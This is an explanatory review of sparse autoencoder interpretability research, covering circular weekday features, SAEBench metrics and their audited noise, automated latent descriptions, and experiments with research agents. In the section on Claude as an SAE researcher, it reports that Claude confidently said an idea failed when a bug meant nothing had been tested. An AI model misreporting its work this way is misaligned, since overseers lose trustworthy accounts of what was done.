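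The team divided about 25,000 latents from layer 7 of GPT-2 into 1,000 clusters and looked at plots of roughly 500 of those clusters. For Mistral 7B, a larger open model, they inspected about 2,000 of 2,700 clusters. They found circles for days, months and years in GPT-2, and for days and months in Mistral. They saw no other obviously interesting and clearly irreducible features in Mistral.

The circle was usually clearest in the second and third principal components, because the first mostly tracked how strongly the cluster fired. A plot of the first two would have shown the circle from the side. Colouring each point by its token made the calendar order visible. In Mistral, "weekend" lay between Saturday and Sunday, and "winter" between December and January, so the order is unlikely to be an accident of the plot.

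### Two scores for a cloud of points

A two-dimensional plot can also show two ordinary features at once. Engels and colleagues call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift splits it into independent parts, like latitude and longitude, or into parts that never occur together. They define a score for each case.

The **separability index** is

$$S(\mathbf{f}) = \min I(\mathbf{a};\mathbf{b})$$

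Here **a** and **b** are the two coordinates of the points after a rotation, and *I* is their mutual information, or how much knowing one coordinate reveals about the other. The index is the lowest value of *I* over all rotations. It stays above zero for points spread around a circle of radius one, because under any rotation, if **a** is 0.6, **b** can only be 0.8 or −0.8.

The index uses the minimum over rotations because independent features can look dependent when the axes are rotated. Suppose four equally common points lie at the corners of a square, (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). Knowing the first coordinate reveals nothing about the second, so the index is 0. After a rotation of 45 degrees, the mutual information between the coordinates is 1 bit. The index can also fail to detect a circular feature. Four equally common seasons, evenly spaced around a circle, form the corners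 of a square, so they would score 0, as two independent features would.

The **mixture index** is

$$M_\epsilon(\mathbf{f}) = \max_{\mathbf{v},\,c}\; P\left(|\mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{f}+c| < \epsilon\sqrt{E[(\mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{f}+c)^2]}\right)$$

The measure finds the narrow straight band across the plot that covers the largest share of points. The vector **v** and the number *c* set the band's angle and position, and ε sets its width relative to the points' typical distance from its centre line. If two features never occur together, half of the points might lie along one axis and half along the other, so a band along either axis would cover at least 50% of them. For points spread evenly around a circle, the best band covers only about 22% when ε = 0.1.

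A feature that needs two dimensions should therefore have a high *S* and a low *M*. The team averaged both indices over several pairs of neighbouring principal components and ranked GPT-2's 1,000 clusters by *S* × (1 − *M*). The cluster for days ranked 9th, the one for years 15th and the one for months 28th. The team had already identified all three by hand.

A random ranking would put all three clusters in the top 28 about once in 50,000 times, so the scores do reflect something relevant. But the result depends on how the two indices are combined. When the team ranked the clusters on each index separately and used the worse of the two positions, the days came 8th and the years 12th, but the months fell to 105th.

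An agent with only the first ranking could have opened 28 plots instead of 1,000. If it had stopped at ten, it would have found only the days of the week. It would still have needed to plot the right components, colour the points by token and recognize the calendar, because many shapes other than circles can have a high *S* and a low *M*. The team did not find comparably clear concepts in the eight clusters that ranked above the days. An agent also would not have computed these indices unless it already suspected that some features need more than one dimension.

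Engels and colleagues do not know why they found so few interpretable cases. They may have failed to understand some high-scoring clusters, or most such features may have more than two dimensions. Their clustering may have been too weak, or few such features may exist. The scores don't show which explanation is right, because a high-scoring cluster with no recognizable meaning fits several of them.

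### Whether models use the circles

A circle in a plot could be a by-product that the model never uses. To test this, Engels and colleagues gave models 49 weekday prompts, such as "Two days from Monday is", and 144 month prompts, such as "Four months from January is".

| Model | Weekdays correct | Months correct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 8B | 29 of 49 | 143 of 144 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 of 49 | 125 of 144 |
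| GPT-2 | 8 of 49 | 10 of 144 |

Random guessing would get about 7 weekdays and 12 months right, so GPT-2 has the circles but cannot do the arithmetic.

For the other two models, the team changed the activations on the starting day or month. They fitted a probe to find the day or month's position on the circle, moved that position to another day or month, and replaced the rest of the activations with an average over all prompts. They made 294 such changes for weekdays and 1,584 for months. In early layers, this affected the answer almost as much as replacing the whole layer with activations from a prompt about the other day or month.

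The team also tested the plane they had found by clustering latents. They measured the model's score for the original answer minus its score for the answer that the new day implies, so a lower number means a more successful change. On layer 8 of Mistral, the difference was −2.01 with the SAE plane and −2.58 with a probe fitted directly to the task. On layer 6, the SAE plane from layer 8 still gave −2.32, while the layer-8 probe gave 0.03. The SAE plane was therefore slightly less effective than the probe on layer 8, but it transferred much better to layer 6.

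These tests show that the circle carries the starting day or month. Engels and colleagues suggested that the model might do the sum by moving around the circle, but the tests do not show this. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B uses ordinary addition instead. For "six months after August", it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February.

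Feucht and colleagues' best evidence comes from copying part of the model's activations from a month prompt into an unrelated addition prompt. In more than 60% of cases, the model then gave the expected sum, such as 14, or that sum plus 100. It never answered with a month. The copied activations also distinguished sums of 3 and 15, although both lead to March. At the position where the model answers, it combines the inputs around layer 18, but the researchers could not reliably find a circle for the answer until layers 22 to 25. Both sets of results can be right, because changing the starting day changes the answer however the model does the sum. The researchers studied only one model, so other models may use the circle differently.

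### Ring or seven points

Engels and colleagues noted that the seven days of the week formed a circle of separate points with nothing in between. To test whether the model also represented the positions between them, they tried phrases such as "very late on Monday", which moved the point for Monday towards Tuesday, and "very early on Monday", which moved it towards Sunday. Olah had proposed a similar test in Anthropic's notes, in which finding "midnight on Tuesday" between Tuesday and Wednesday would favour one continuous feature over a collection of one-dimensional ones.

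Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, repeated the test with clock times, mainly in Llama 3.1 8B. The points shifted in the expected directions, but by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size.

They then had the model complete sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving the activations halfway to the next day along the ring changed the predicted time by less than 0.02 hours, while a move of the same size in a direction off the ring changed it by one to two hours. The model represents the time of day mostly outside the plane of the circle.

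As prompts went from "always on Monday" towards an even split with another day, the points moved inwards from one of the two days instead of around the ring, so uncertainty between two days did not fill the gaps either. In ordinary web text, the points for each day were widely scattered until the researchers subtracted the shift that each context causes in all seven days. The points then formed seven separate clusters.

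By Olah's criterion, this favours seven one-dimensional features arranged in a circle. Gupta and colleagues point out that weekdays are a discrete concept, so their result may not carry over to a continuous one like colour. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) also argues that curved structures are compatible with one-dimensional features. It recovers such structure from the activation strengths of selected latents, without using their directions. On either view, examining a single latent cannot reveal the arrangement.

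### Curves that measure line length

The clearest later example is *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), which studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in fixed-width text. The model receives only tokens, so it has to track the number of characters in the current line and work out whether the next word will fit.

A linear probe predicted the character count with an R² of 0.985, where 1 is perfect. A model can store the count along a curve and still produce a score this high, though an agent could reasonably have concluded from the score that the model stores it along a single direction. Similarly, on a spiral staircase you can tell which step you are on from height alone, even though the steps also turn.

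The researchers first tried probes and interventions without looking at the model's latents, and made little progress. They later realized that their probes had targeted quantities the model does not represent cleanly. They then examined a diagram of the latents behind one prediction and noticed two that fired at overlapping positions, around 35–55 and 45–65 characters into a line. By averaging each latent's activation at every character count, they found a family of ten such latents. The family made them suspect a curve, so they noticed the pattern by inspection before they measured it.

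The average activations for counts from 1 to 150 formed a twisting curve. Six dimensions captured 95% of their variation, and the ten latents reconstructed the curve closely. Removing those dimensions greatly increased the model's loss only when the next token was a line break. Replacing the activations with the average for a different count changed where the model broke the line. These results are stronger evidence for a curve than the weekday plots, because every count along the curve occurs in real text. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* found that automatic descriptions of single latents often miss their role in counting.

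### Searches that start from scores

Bhalla and colleagues tested whether better scores could find such groups without a person recognizing them first. They took nine latents from Llama 3.1 8B, three each for colours, days and temperature. Cosine similarity between decoder directions, the basis of the 2024 clustering, failed to sort them into these three groups. Latents that cover different parts of a curve need not point in similar directions.

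Measures of which latents fire together worked better. One was the Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets. It sets *s*ᵢ to 1 if latent *i* fires and −1 if it does not, and fits the probability of each pattern as

$$p(s) \propto \exp\left(\sum_{i<j} J_{ij}s_is_j + \sum_i h_is_i\right)$$

The numbers *h* account for how often each latent fires, and each *J* measures the remaining direct link between two latents. A strongly negative *J* means the two tend not to fire together, as we would expect of latents for Monday and Tuesday. The method therefore groups latents that exclude each other as well as those that fire together.

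The method recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias when applied to a whole SAE. The researchers already knew these structures because they had chosen the concepts and plotted the model's activations. The method also found a group they had not known about, related to uncertainty and measurement error in scientific text. In that case the score identified the group before qualitative inspection, but could not show what it meant. Bhalla and colleagues call such searches unreliable because many latents belong to more than one structure.

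*Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (Levinson, 2026) relied even more on scores. Levinson looked for triangles and their higher-dimensional equivalents in Gemma 2 9B. A model could use a triangle to represent the probabilities of three possibilities, with each corner representing certainty about one of them. An automatic search selected 13 groups of latents, and a language model described their corners only afterwards.

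But tiling can produce a triangle too. Levinson therefore tested whether a point's position in the triangle predicted the model's next token better than the best single latent did. Five of the 13 groups passed on points near the corners, in the interior or both. None of the three groups built from randomly assigned latents passed. A second test, which pushed activations towards a corner and checked whether the text changed to match, was less convincing because one random group scored 0.358, higher than all but one of the real groups tested.

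That one real group scored 0.419 and seems to track grammatical person. It passed the prediction test only near the corners, and the language model could not reliably identify one of its three corners. Levinson presents the results as preliminary.

Other searches still combine scores with inspection. *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders* (2025) uses an autoencoder designed to find curved structures directly. Its most prominent examples came from about an hour of numerical and visual filtering, and it also shows the first four latents, unselected, for comparison.

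## Evidence from benchmarks and language-model graders

People found polysemantic neurons, absorption and circular features by looking at examples, labelled cases and plots. Researchers have since built many automated scores, some of them to measure problems that people had found by inspection. An agent can run these scores on every SAE it trains, so it might now catch problems that only a person would have caught in 2023.

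### SAEBench

Karvonen and colleagues released SAEBench in 2025 along with more than 200 SAEs of seven designs. The suite has eight evaluations:

| Evaluation | What it measures |
| --- | --- |
| Loss recovered | How well the model predicts text from the rebuilt activations |
| Automated interpretability | How well a written description of a latent predicts where it fires |
| Sparse probing | How well one or a few latents pick out a labelled concept, such as a profession |
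| RAVEL | Whether changing latents can alter one fact about a city or person and leave the others alone |
| Feature absorption | How much of a first-letter feature sits in latents other than the main one |
| Unlearning | Whether suppressing latents removes knowledge of dangerous biology but keeps other knowledge |
| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Whether removing a few latents makes a biased classifier fairer |
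| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Whether removing the latents for one class harms only that class's probe |

The suite also records dead latents, very frequent latents and the length ratio, which can indicate shrinkage. An agent running the suite would see those anomalies and, at least for first letters, absorption. It would not see latents arranged in a circle, because none of the eight evaluations examines how a group of latents is arranged.

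SCR and TPP both test disentanglement, or whether separate concepts have separate latents. For SCR, the researchers train a classifier on biographies of male professors and female nurses only, so it learns to rely on gender as well as profession. They then set the latents most related to gender to zero and test the classifier on balanced data. The score is the share of the possible improvement:

$$S = \frac{A_{\text{after}} - A_{\text{before}}}{A_{\text{best}} - A_{\text{before}}}$$

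Here *A* is accuracy, and the best accuracy comes from a classifier trained directly on profession. If accuracy rises from 0.65 to 0.75 and the best accuracy is 0.95, the score is 0.33. For TPP, the researchers train one probe per class and remove the latents most relevant to one class. If removing the nurse latents lowers the nurse probe's accuracy by 0.30 and the other probes' accuracy by 0.05 on average, the score is 0.25.

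Matryoshka SAEs, which have nested groups of latents, reconstructed activations slightly less well than several other designs at the same L0 but had the least absorption. At an L0 of 40 to 200, they also had the best scores on RAVEL, SCR and TPP, and were best or nearly best on sparse probing. They led by 30–40% on SCR and absorption. Most designs got worse at SCR as they grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, while Matryoshka SAEs generally improved. An agent with SAEBench could therefore have chosen this design without reading any examples.

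Matryoshka SAEs often had no advantage above an L0 of 200, and their lead on SCR did not appear on the smaller Pythia-160M model.

A score designed to measure one anomaly can also be misleading because of another. In the first version of SAEBench, from December 2024, SAEs with the original ReLU design showed less absorption than others. After Karvonen and colleagues improved the training method, the same design showed the most. They inspected the earlier SAEs and concluded that a high share of dead latents had probably produced the good scores. This is plausible because a dead latent cannot take over another latent's role. Choosing SAEs by absorption score alone would have favored those with many dead latents. The suite also reported the dead-latent count, but someone had to connect it to the absorption scores.

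### An audit of the scores

David Chanin, a co-author of both SAEBench and the absorption study, later checked whether the suite's scores deserve trust. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited six evaluations, including a newer version of sparse probing that uses 113 datasets instead of five. The audit had three tests:

1. Run each evaluation five times on the same SAE with different random seeds. Any difference between the scores is noise.
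2. Train several SAEs and score them repeatedly during training. A good score should rise as an SAE trains, and it should separate one SAE from another.
3. Train SAEs on artificial activations built from known features, and check whether the scores agree with how well each SAE recovered those features.

The first test also gives the smallest difference between two single runs that is unlikely to be noise. If *s* is the standard deviation over the five runs, this difference is

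$$|\Delta| = 2.78 \times s\sqrt{2} \approx 3.93\,s$$

The √2 is there because both scores vary, and 2.78 is the factor for 95% confidence with five runs. For a Gemma Scope SAE with 65,000 latents, the results included:

| Score | Mean | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RAVEL, disentanglement | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Newer sparse probing, 5 latents | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
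| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| SCR, 10 latents removed | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| TPP, 50 latents removed | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

For TPP with 50 latents, two runs would have to differ by almost as much as the score itself before the difference meant anything.

SCR and TPP also failed the second test. When the evaluation removed 500 latents, both scores fell as the SAEs trained. For two of the four SAEs, SCR fell even when the evaluation removed only the standard 10. An agent that stopped training when SCR peaked would have stopped much too early.

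Chanin then trained four Matryoshka SAEs that differed only in their number of nested levels, each with three random seeds. Researchers, and presumably agents, make this kind of comparison most often. Only seven of 34 metrics distinguished the four variants better than chance. On several of the others, including SCR with 10 latents, a different variant scored best for each seed.

The ranking of the SAEs also depended on the metric. For very different SAEs, the average rank correlation between metrics was 0.44, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. For the four similar SAEs it was 0.08, so an agent could have picked almost any of them as the best by choosing the metric.

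Four of the seven metrics that worked measure reconstruction, so an agent that kept only the most discriminating metrics would rely mostly on scores that can improve while latents get worse. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, gave the SAEs the correct number of latents and the correct L0, and made all features equally common. One SAE explained about 67% of the variance but recovered only three features. Another SAE, which keeps a fixed number of latents on every token, recovered 99.9% of them, so the task was possible.

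When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, each of the four SAE designs explained 71% of the variance. But three of the designs recovered only 7–9% of the features, and the fourth recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most frequent. A researcher reading the latents of such an SAE could not notice the missing features.

In Chanin's own test on artificial data, sparse probing scores agreed well with the recovery of true features, with correlations of up to 0.87, but SCR scores did not. An ideal SAE made from the true features scored lower on SCR than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. With 500 latents removed, SCR's correlation with recovery was −0.64, so better SAEs tended to score lower. The test could not cover automated interpretability or RAVEL, because both need real language.

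Chanin left the absorption score out of the audit because it diagnoses one specific failure and is not meant to measure general quality. The audit therefore doesn't measure how noisy that score is or how it changes during training.

These findings weaken the case for Matryoshka SAEs, because they led on SCR and TPP, the two evaluations that Chanin advises against using. The remaining support comes mainly from their results on RAVEL, which passed the tests that could be applied to it, and on absorption. That is still support from more than one metric, and there is a clear reason why nested groups should reduce absorption.

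### How automated interpretation works

Sparse probing and absorption both need labelled concepts, so they can check only a small part of an SAE. Automated interpretation needs no labels and can cover every latent. It is the closest thing in the suite to a person reading examples. Karvonen and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. Pick 1,000 latents that are not dead and run the SAE on 2 million tokens of text, in passages of 128 tokens.
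2. For each latent, collect the passages on which it fires most strongly, plus others drawn at random, with stronger firings more likely to come up.
3. Mark the tokens on which the latent fires and ask a language model to describe what they have in common.
4. Build a test set of 14 new passages: two on which the latent fires most strongly, two chosen by strength as in step 2, and ten at random.
5. Give a language model the description and the unmarked passages, and ask it which ones activate the latent. The score is the share of correct answers.

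The score has a high baseline. Most latents fire rarely, so usually none of the ten random passages activates the latent. A judge that answered "no" for all 14 passages would then get ten right, or 71%. The average of 0.839 in Chanin's audit is therefore less impressive than it would be if the baseline were 50%.

The last step has several versions. In detection, the version above, the judge decides whether a latent fires anywhere in a passage. In fuzzing, the judge decides whether the latent fires on a marked token. In simulation, the judge predicts how strongly the latent fires on each token, which takes a lot of compute and needs a more capable model.

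The choice of examples in step 2 also matters. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* showed that the most strongly activating examples can mislead a human reader, and they mislead language models too. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) found that descriptions scored significantly better when the examples came from the whole range of activations instead of only the top. Showing more than about 40 examples made little difference.

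### Graders compared with people

A low score can mean that the latent has no clear meaning, that the description was bad or that the judge made mistakes. In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) removed the description from the test. They gave readers five short passages, four of which made a latent fire at similar strength. The reader had to find the fifth, which a random guess would do 20% of the time.

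Paulo and Belrose did the task themselves for 56 latents from a small language model, SmolLM2 135M, and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet do the same. The humans were right 65% of the time on average, and 78% for the strongest activations. The rank correlation between the human scores and Claude's was 0.85. On a smaller set of 40 latents, two people agreed about as well, at 0.87. Most latents were somewhat easier for the people to understand than for Claude, so Claude's scores did not depend on patterns too obscure for a person to follow.

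The comparison covers few latents, and the human readers had designed the test. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), a study of image models, also found that language-model scores agreed with people's, but it compared them on only two units. When Paulo and Belrose replaced the language model with a small program that only measured how similar the passages were, the correlation with human scores fell to 0.48.

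The same task can test whether a latent's meaning changes with how strongly it activates. Paulo and Belrose chose five passages that all activated the latent, four at one strength and one at another. If the latent only marked whether one thing was present, the odd passage would be impossible to spot. Llama 3.1 70B found it 51% of the time when four passages were among the strongest activations and one was among the weakest. This rules out the view that most latents only mark whether one thing is present.

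Language models are reasonable substitutes for human readers on this task, but they are given the same kind of evidence, so they miss the same things.

### Silence that examples cannot show

Automated interpretation is poorly suited to finding absorption because step 2 includes only examples on which the latent fires. Sampling from the whole range of nonzero activations does not help, since the latent's activation is zero on the cases it misses.

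The ten random passages in step 4 could include missed cases, but this is unlikely. If a topic occurs in one passage out of 1,000 and its latent misses half of those, ten random passages would include a missed one for about one such latent in 200.

When a property is common, the length of the passages hides the gap. In the earlier example, the "starts with S" latent fired on 4% of tokens and missed "short". A 128-token passage has a 99.5% chance of containing at least one token on which the latent fires. The judge only has to decide whether the latent fires somewhere in the passage, so its answer is right whether or not "short" has been absorbed.

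Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested how often latents fail to fire on relevant text. They gave a language model 15 passages that activate a latent and asked it to write ten similar ones. A latent's sensitivity is the share of new passages on which it fires. Anthropic had measured the same thing in 2024 by searching existing text for a few concepts, but generating new text makes it practical to test thousands of latents.

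The language model is not given a description of the latent. In early trials, adding one made the new passages less likely to activate the latent, apparently because many descriptions were too broad. For example, if a latent responds only to vaccines but its description is "medicine", the description would lead to passages on surgery. The latent would then seem to fail, even though only the description was wrong.

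Tian and colleagues applied this to an SAE with about a million latents on Gemma 2 2B. Most latents did well. But of the 1,347 latents with an automated interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 fired on at most half of the new passages, and 23 of those fired on at most a fifth. An agent that used only the interpretability score would have counted all 82 among the SAE's best latents.

To check that the new passages were fair, the researchers rated 102 passages without knowing where each came from. They judged 79% of the passages that had failed to activate a latent to be indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of those that had activated it. Only one of the 62 passages that had failed seemed unrelated. Most of the failures were therefore on text that people would expect to activate the latent.

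Average sensitivity fell as SAEs grew, from 0.92–0.94 with 65,000 latents to 0.85–0.87 with a million. It also fell in Matryoshka SAEs, even though absorption worsens only slightly as they grow. This may be because latents fail to fire for reasons other than absorption. Tian and colleagues treat absorption as a special case of low sensitivity, but their test does not identify why a latent fails to fire, so showing that absorption is responsible would still require ablations like those for "short".

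The test also leaves out many latents, including 79% of those in the widest SAEs. A latent must have 15 examples in 2 million tokens and must still fire when the researchers shorten its passages to about 21 tokens. Rare latents and those that depend on long contexts, which are also hard for people to judge, mostly went untested.

### Random models and random latents

Automated scores can also be high when there is little to find. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, after replacing the models' weights with random numbers. In some cases they kept the original token embeddings. They then scored 100 latents per SAE by fuzzing.

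In the largest model, the scores for random and trained versions overlapped. Reconstruction measures were often similar too. The gap was wider in small models. This fits an earlier result from Bricken and colleagues, whose scores clearly separated a trained one-layer model from a random one.

A further control scored near chance, which suggests the scores were not meaningless. For this control, the researchers kept the trained model but gave each token a new random vector every time it occurred. In the random models, a token always has the same vector, so an SAE can learn latents that each respond to one word. A description such as "the word 'table'" is easy to write and test.

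Heap and colleagues used entropy to measure how a latent's activation spreads over different tokens. Entropy is 0 bits if all the activation falls on one token and 3 bits if it falls equally on eight. In the trained model, entropy rose from early to late layers, which is expected if later layers represent more abstract things. In the random models, it tended to stay lower. Entropy can therefore help distinguish trained from random models, but someone must first suspect that latents with good scores might just be detecting single words.

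This result is about the scores, and Heap and colleagues do not claim that SAEs learn nothing from trained models. Karvonen and colleagues ran a similar check on Pythia-1B with their own suite of metrics and found that SAEs on the trained model generally scored significantly higher, except on TPP. They warn that most of their metrics are meant for comparing SAEs on the same model, so this check is not decisive either.

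In 2026, Korznikov and colleagues used trained models and made parts of the SAE random instead. They had three versions:

- **Frozen decoder:** the latents' directions stay at random values, and only the encoder learns.
- **Frozen encoder:** the weights that decide where a latent fires stay random, and the SAE learns only the thresholds and the decoder.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** the directions start at random values and can move, but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with where they started.

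These baselines reportedly perform about as well as fully trained SAEs, scoring 0.87 against the SAEs' 0.90 on automated interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on RAVEL. If so, none of the three scores can show that an SAE has learned the model's features.

The closest matches came from the soft-frozen version, whose latents are not entirely random. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting direction can have a similarity of 0.6 to any direction perpendicular to the starting one. Two random directions in this model's 2,304-dimensional activations typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Training can therefore align a soft-frozen latent with a feature far more closely than chance would, even if its starting direction was unrelated to that feature.

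The fully frozen versions did worse, explaining 58% and 60% of the variance, against 85% for a trained SAE. With a frozen decoder, the RAVEL score was at most 0.62, against 0.72–0.74. With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of latents had an automated interpretability score above 0.7. In sparse probing, however, the frozen decoder matched the trained SAE at one setting, where both scored 0.70. Sparse probing depends only on where latents fire, which the frozen-decoder version could still learn. With tens of thousands of latents, some will also match a concept by chance.

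A high score is therefore weak evidence by itself, although most of the scores do fall when an SAE has much less freedom to learn. An agent could run a baseline like these for every SAE and report the difference between the two scores instead of the raw score. The difference would not reveal absorption or a circle, because an SAE can have both and still score far above a random one.

### An agent that tests its own descriptions

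A system that can run experiments can test a description on texts beyond the examples it was given. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, built InterpAgent, a system of language-model agents that treats each description of a latent as a hypothesis. It starts with a one-shot description, writes 12 texts that should activate the latent if the description is right and 12 similar texts that should not, and runs them all through the model. It then scores the description on seven metrics, looks at where the description failed and proposes a revision, for up to four rounds in the main experiment.

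For one latent in Gemma 2, the one-shot description was about knowledge and understanding in technology and troubleshooting. It left out that the text was informal French, which all the revised descriptions included. A reader who looked only at the topic of the examples would have kept the wrong description.

Marin-Llobet and Ferrando counted how often a revised description came out on top:

| Language model | Latents | One-shot description best | A revised description best |
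| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o mini | 1,600 | 36.6% | 63.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 300 | 20.8% | 79.2% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 60 | 16.7% | 83.3% |

These win rates are weaker evidence than they seem. If the loop runs all four rounds, four revised descriptions compete against one original, so a revised one would win 80% of the time even if all five were equally good. The rates for Gemini and Claude are close to 80%, and the rate for GPT-4o mini is well below it. The same seven metrics were also used both to guide the revisions and to pick the winner. The French example is better evidence that testing can improve a description, but the win rates do not show how often it does.

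InterpAgent also flags a latent as polysemantic when two descriptions with different meanings both score well and neither beats the other across the metrics. It flagged one latent for which one description was about code and equations and the other about medical research. The flag improves on one-shot descriptions because a single label would have hidden the conflict.

The flag depends on someone or something proposing both meanings. Bricken and colleagues' neuron, which responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text, is a difficult case. The agent writes its 12 negative texts to closely match its first examples. If those examples were all citations, the negative texts would probably be similar prose without citations, and the agent would probably not test Korean text. It would be less likely to miss the other meanings if it started with examples from several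 datasets and at all activation strengths.

This method could detect absorption, because the agent writes texts on which the latent should fire. If a "starts with S" latent fails to fire on 10% of S words, a test of 12 such words will include at least one miss about 72% of the time. But the agent's task is to improve the description, so it could respond to a miss by changing "words that start with S" to "some words that start with S", which fits the latent better and removes the evidence of a problem. To find absorption, it would have to consider whether the latent is at fault, then look for another latent that fires on the missed words.

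For the topic-tracking latents that Sun and colleagues found, an agent would also have to compare examples within one text before comparing across texts.

Detecting a circle requires examining several latents together, because a "Monday" latent would pass every test in the loop on its own. InterpAgent's search component, FeatureFinder, could probably find all seven weekday latents if given labelled groups of prompts for each day. It tests latents one at a time for how well they separate the groups, so it would return a list of seven good latents. The procedure doesn't include plotting them together, which would show that Sunday is next to Monday.

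## Evidence from experiments with research agents

Unlike InterpAgent, which follows a fixed procedure, a research agent that writes its own code could plot the seven weekday latents, or question a result that looks wrong, whenever it had a reason to.

### Claude as an SAE researcher

In *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs* (March 2026), Chanin gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 an SAE benchmark and told it to raise the score. The benchmark, SynthSAEBench, uses artificial activations built from about 16,000 known features. The features are in superposition, and some are correlated or hierarchical, so the benchmark includes the conditions that cause hedging and absorption. Because the features are known, the benchmark can measure how accurately an SAE's latents detect them (F1) and how closely the latents' directions match the features' directions (average cosine similarity).

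In each round of a loop, Claude proposed an idea, wrote the code, trained an SAE for about 20 minutes and wrote a report, which it could read in later rounds. Chanin steered it lightly by editing a list of ideas. The best earlier SAE, a Matryoshka SAE, had an F1 of 0.88. Claude's SAEs reached 0.95 overnight and 0.97 within another day, the same score as a linear probe. The direction match rose from 0.78 to 0.84.

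| Change | Where the idea came from |
| --- | --- |
| Start training with more active latents per token, then lower the number | Claude found the option in Chanin's code |
| Limit how the nested groups of a Matryoshka SAE affect each other's training | An option in Chanin's code, which Chanin hinted at |
| Sort latents by firing rate before forming the nested groups | Chanin |
| Correct the encoder's first answer once | Claude, from a 2010 paper |
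| Give slightly more weight to examples with a high loss | Claude, from a paper on rare concepts |

The fourth change impressed Chanin most. An ordinary SAE encoder computes its values in one step and never checks them. Older methods for finding sparse descriptions start with a guess and correct it repeatedly, and the 2010 paper introduced LISTA, a neural network that approximates this process. Claude turned it into an SAE encoder:

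1. Encode the activations as usual and keep the *k* largest latents.
2. Rebuild the activations and subtract the result from the originals to find what is missing.
3. Multiply the missing part by the encoder's weights, scale the result by 0.3 and add it to the latents' values.
4. Keep the *k* largest latents again.

When two latents can be active, the three-latent SAE from the first section initially encodes token D, (2, 1), by giving latents 1 and 3 a value of 1 each. This rebuilds (1.6, 0.8), which falls short of D by (0.4, 0.2). The encoder's weights turn this difference into corrections of 0.2 and 0.6, which scaling reduces to 0.06 and 0.18. With the corrected values of 1.06 and 1.18, the SAE rebuilds about (1.77, 0.94), and the squared error falls from 0.20 to 0.06.

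A single correction worked best, although in theory more corrections should bring the values closer to the best ones. With more than three corrections, or when the SAE learned the scaling factor or separate weights for each correction, it tended to explain more of the variance but track the true features less well. Chanin attributes this to overfitting. On a real language model, an agent that judged these variants by reconstruction at a fixed L0 would have adopted them. Claude could reject them because the benchmark's true features were known.

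A mistake in Chanin's published pseudo-code may be another reason why extra corrections did badly. From the second correction on, the pseudo-code subtracts the new reconstruction from the previous remainder instead of from the original activations. For token D, the second correction would then start from about (−1.37, −0.74), although only (0.23, 0.06) is missing, and would raise the squared error to 0.96. Claude's real code may not have had this mistake, since pseudo-code is only a sketch, and the mistake would not explain why learning the scaling factor also failed.

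In one round, a bug in Claude's code meant that the experiment tested nothing. Claude did not suspect a bug when it saw the disappointing score, and confidently reported that the idea did not work. When Chanin told it to check whether the code was running, it found the bug and repeated the experiment. Claude also tended to keep building on the first ideas that worked. Chanin thinks the reports from earlier rounds biased it, and suggests hiding them or generating ideas in a separate session.

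A reader of Chanin's post found the final scores odd, because the latents fired almost exactly when they should (an F1 of 0.97) but their directions still differed noticeably from those of the features. The reader asked whether this was hedging, since the SAE had only 4,096 latents for 16,000 features. Chanin had also been surprised, having expected such a narrow SAE to detect features less accurately. A separate test had shown that even a perfect encoder would reach a direction match of only about 0.87 at this width. Claude's task was to raise both scores, which it could do without investigating why they differed.

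Results on real language models have been mixed. The LISTA encoder seems to break on these models with the scaling factor of 0.3, and with smaller factors Chanin could not distinguish its effect from noise. SAEBench's scores often conflicted, with TPP rising while SCR fell, which fits Chanin's later audit of that benchmark. Testing one change properly could cost more than $1,000 in compute.

### Searches that climb noise

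An agent that tries many variants and keeps the best will sometimes keep one that was just lucky. A commenter on Chanin's post had seen this in a study that used AlphaEvolve, a coding agent, to improve probes. A large early gain came from random variation, so the researchers reported their main results on separate data. The commenter also pointed to an automated search by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy in which the last improvement came from changing the random seed.

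In Chanin's audit, repeatedly scoring the same SAE on TPP with 50 latents removed gave a mean of 0.094 and a standard deviation of 0.021. If an agent scored 78 equally good SAEs this way, the best score would on average be about 0.145, or about 2.4 standard deviations above the mean. The agent would report an improvement of more than 50% from noise alone.

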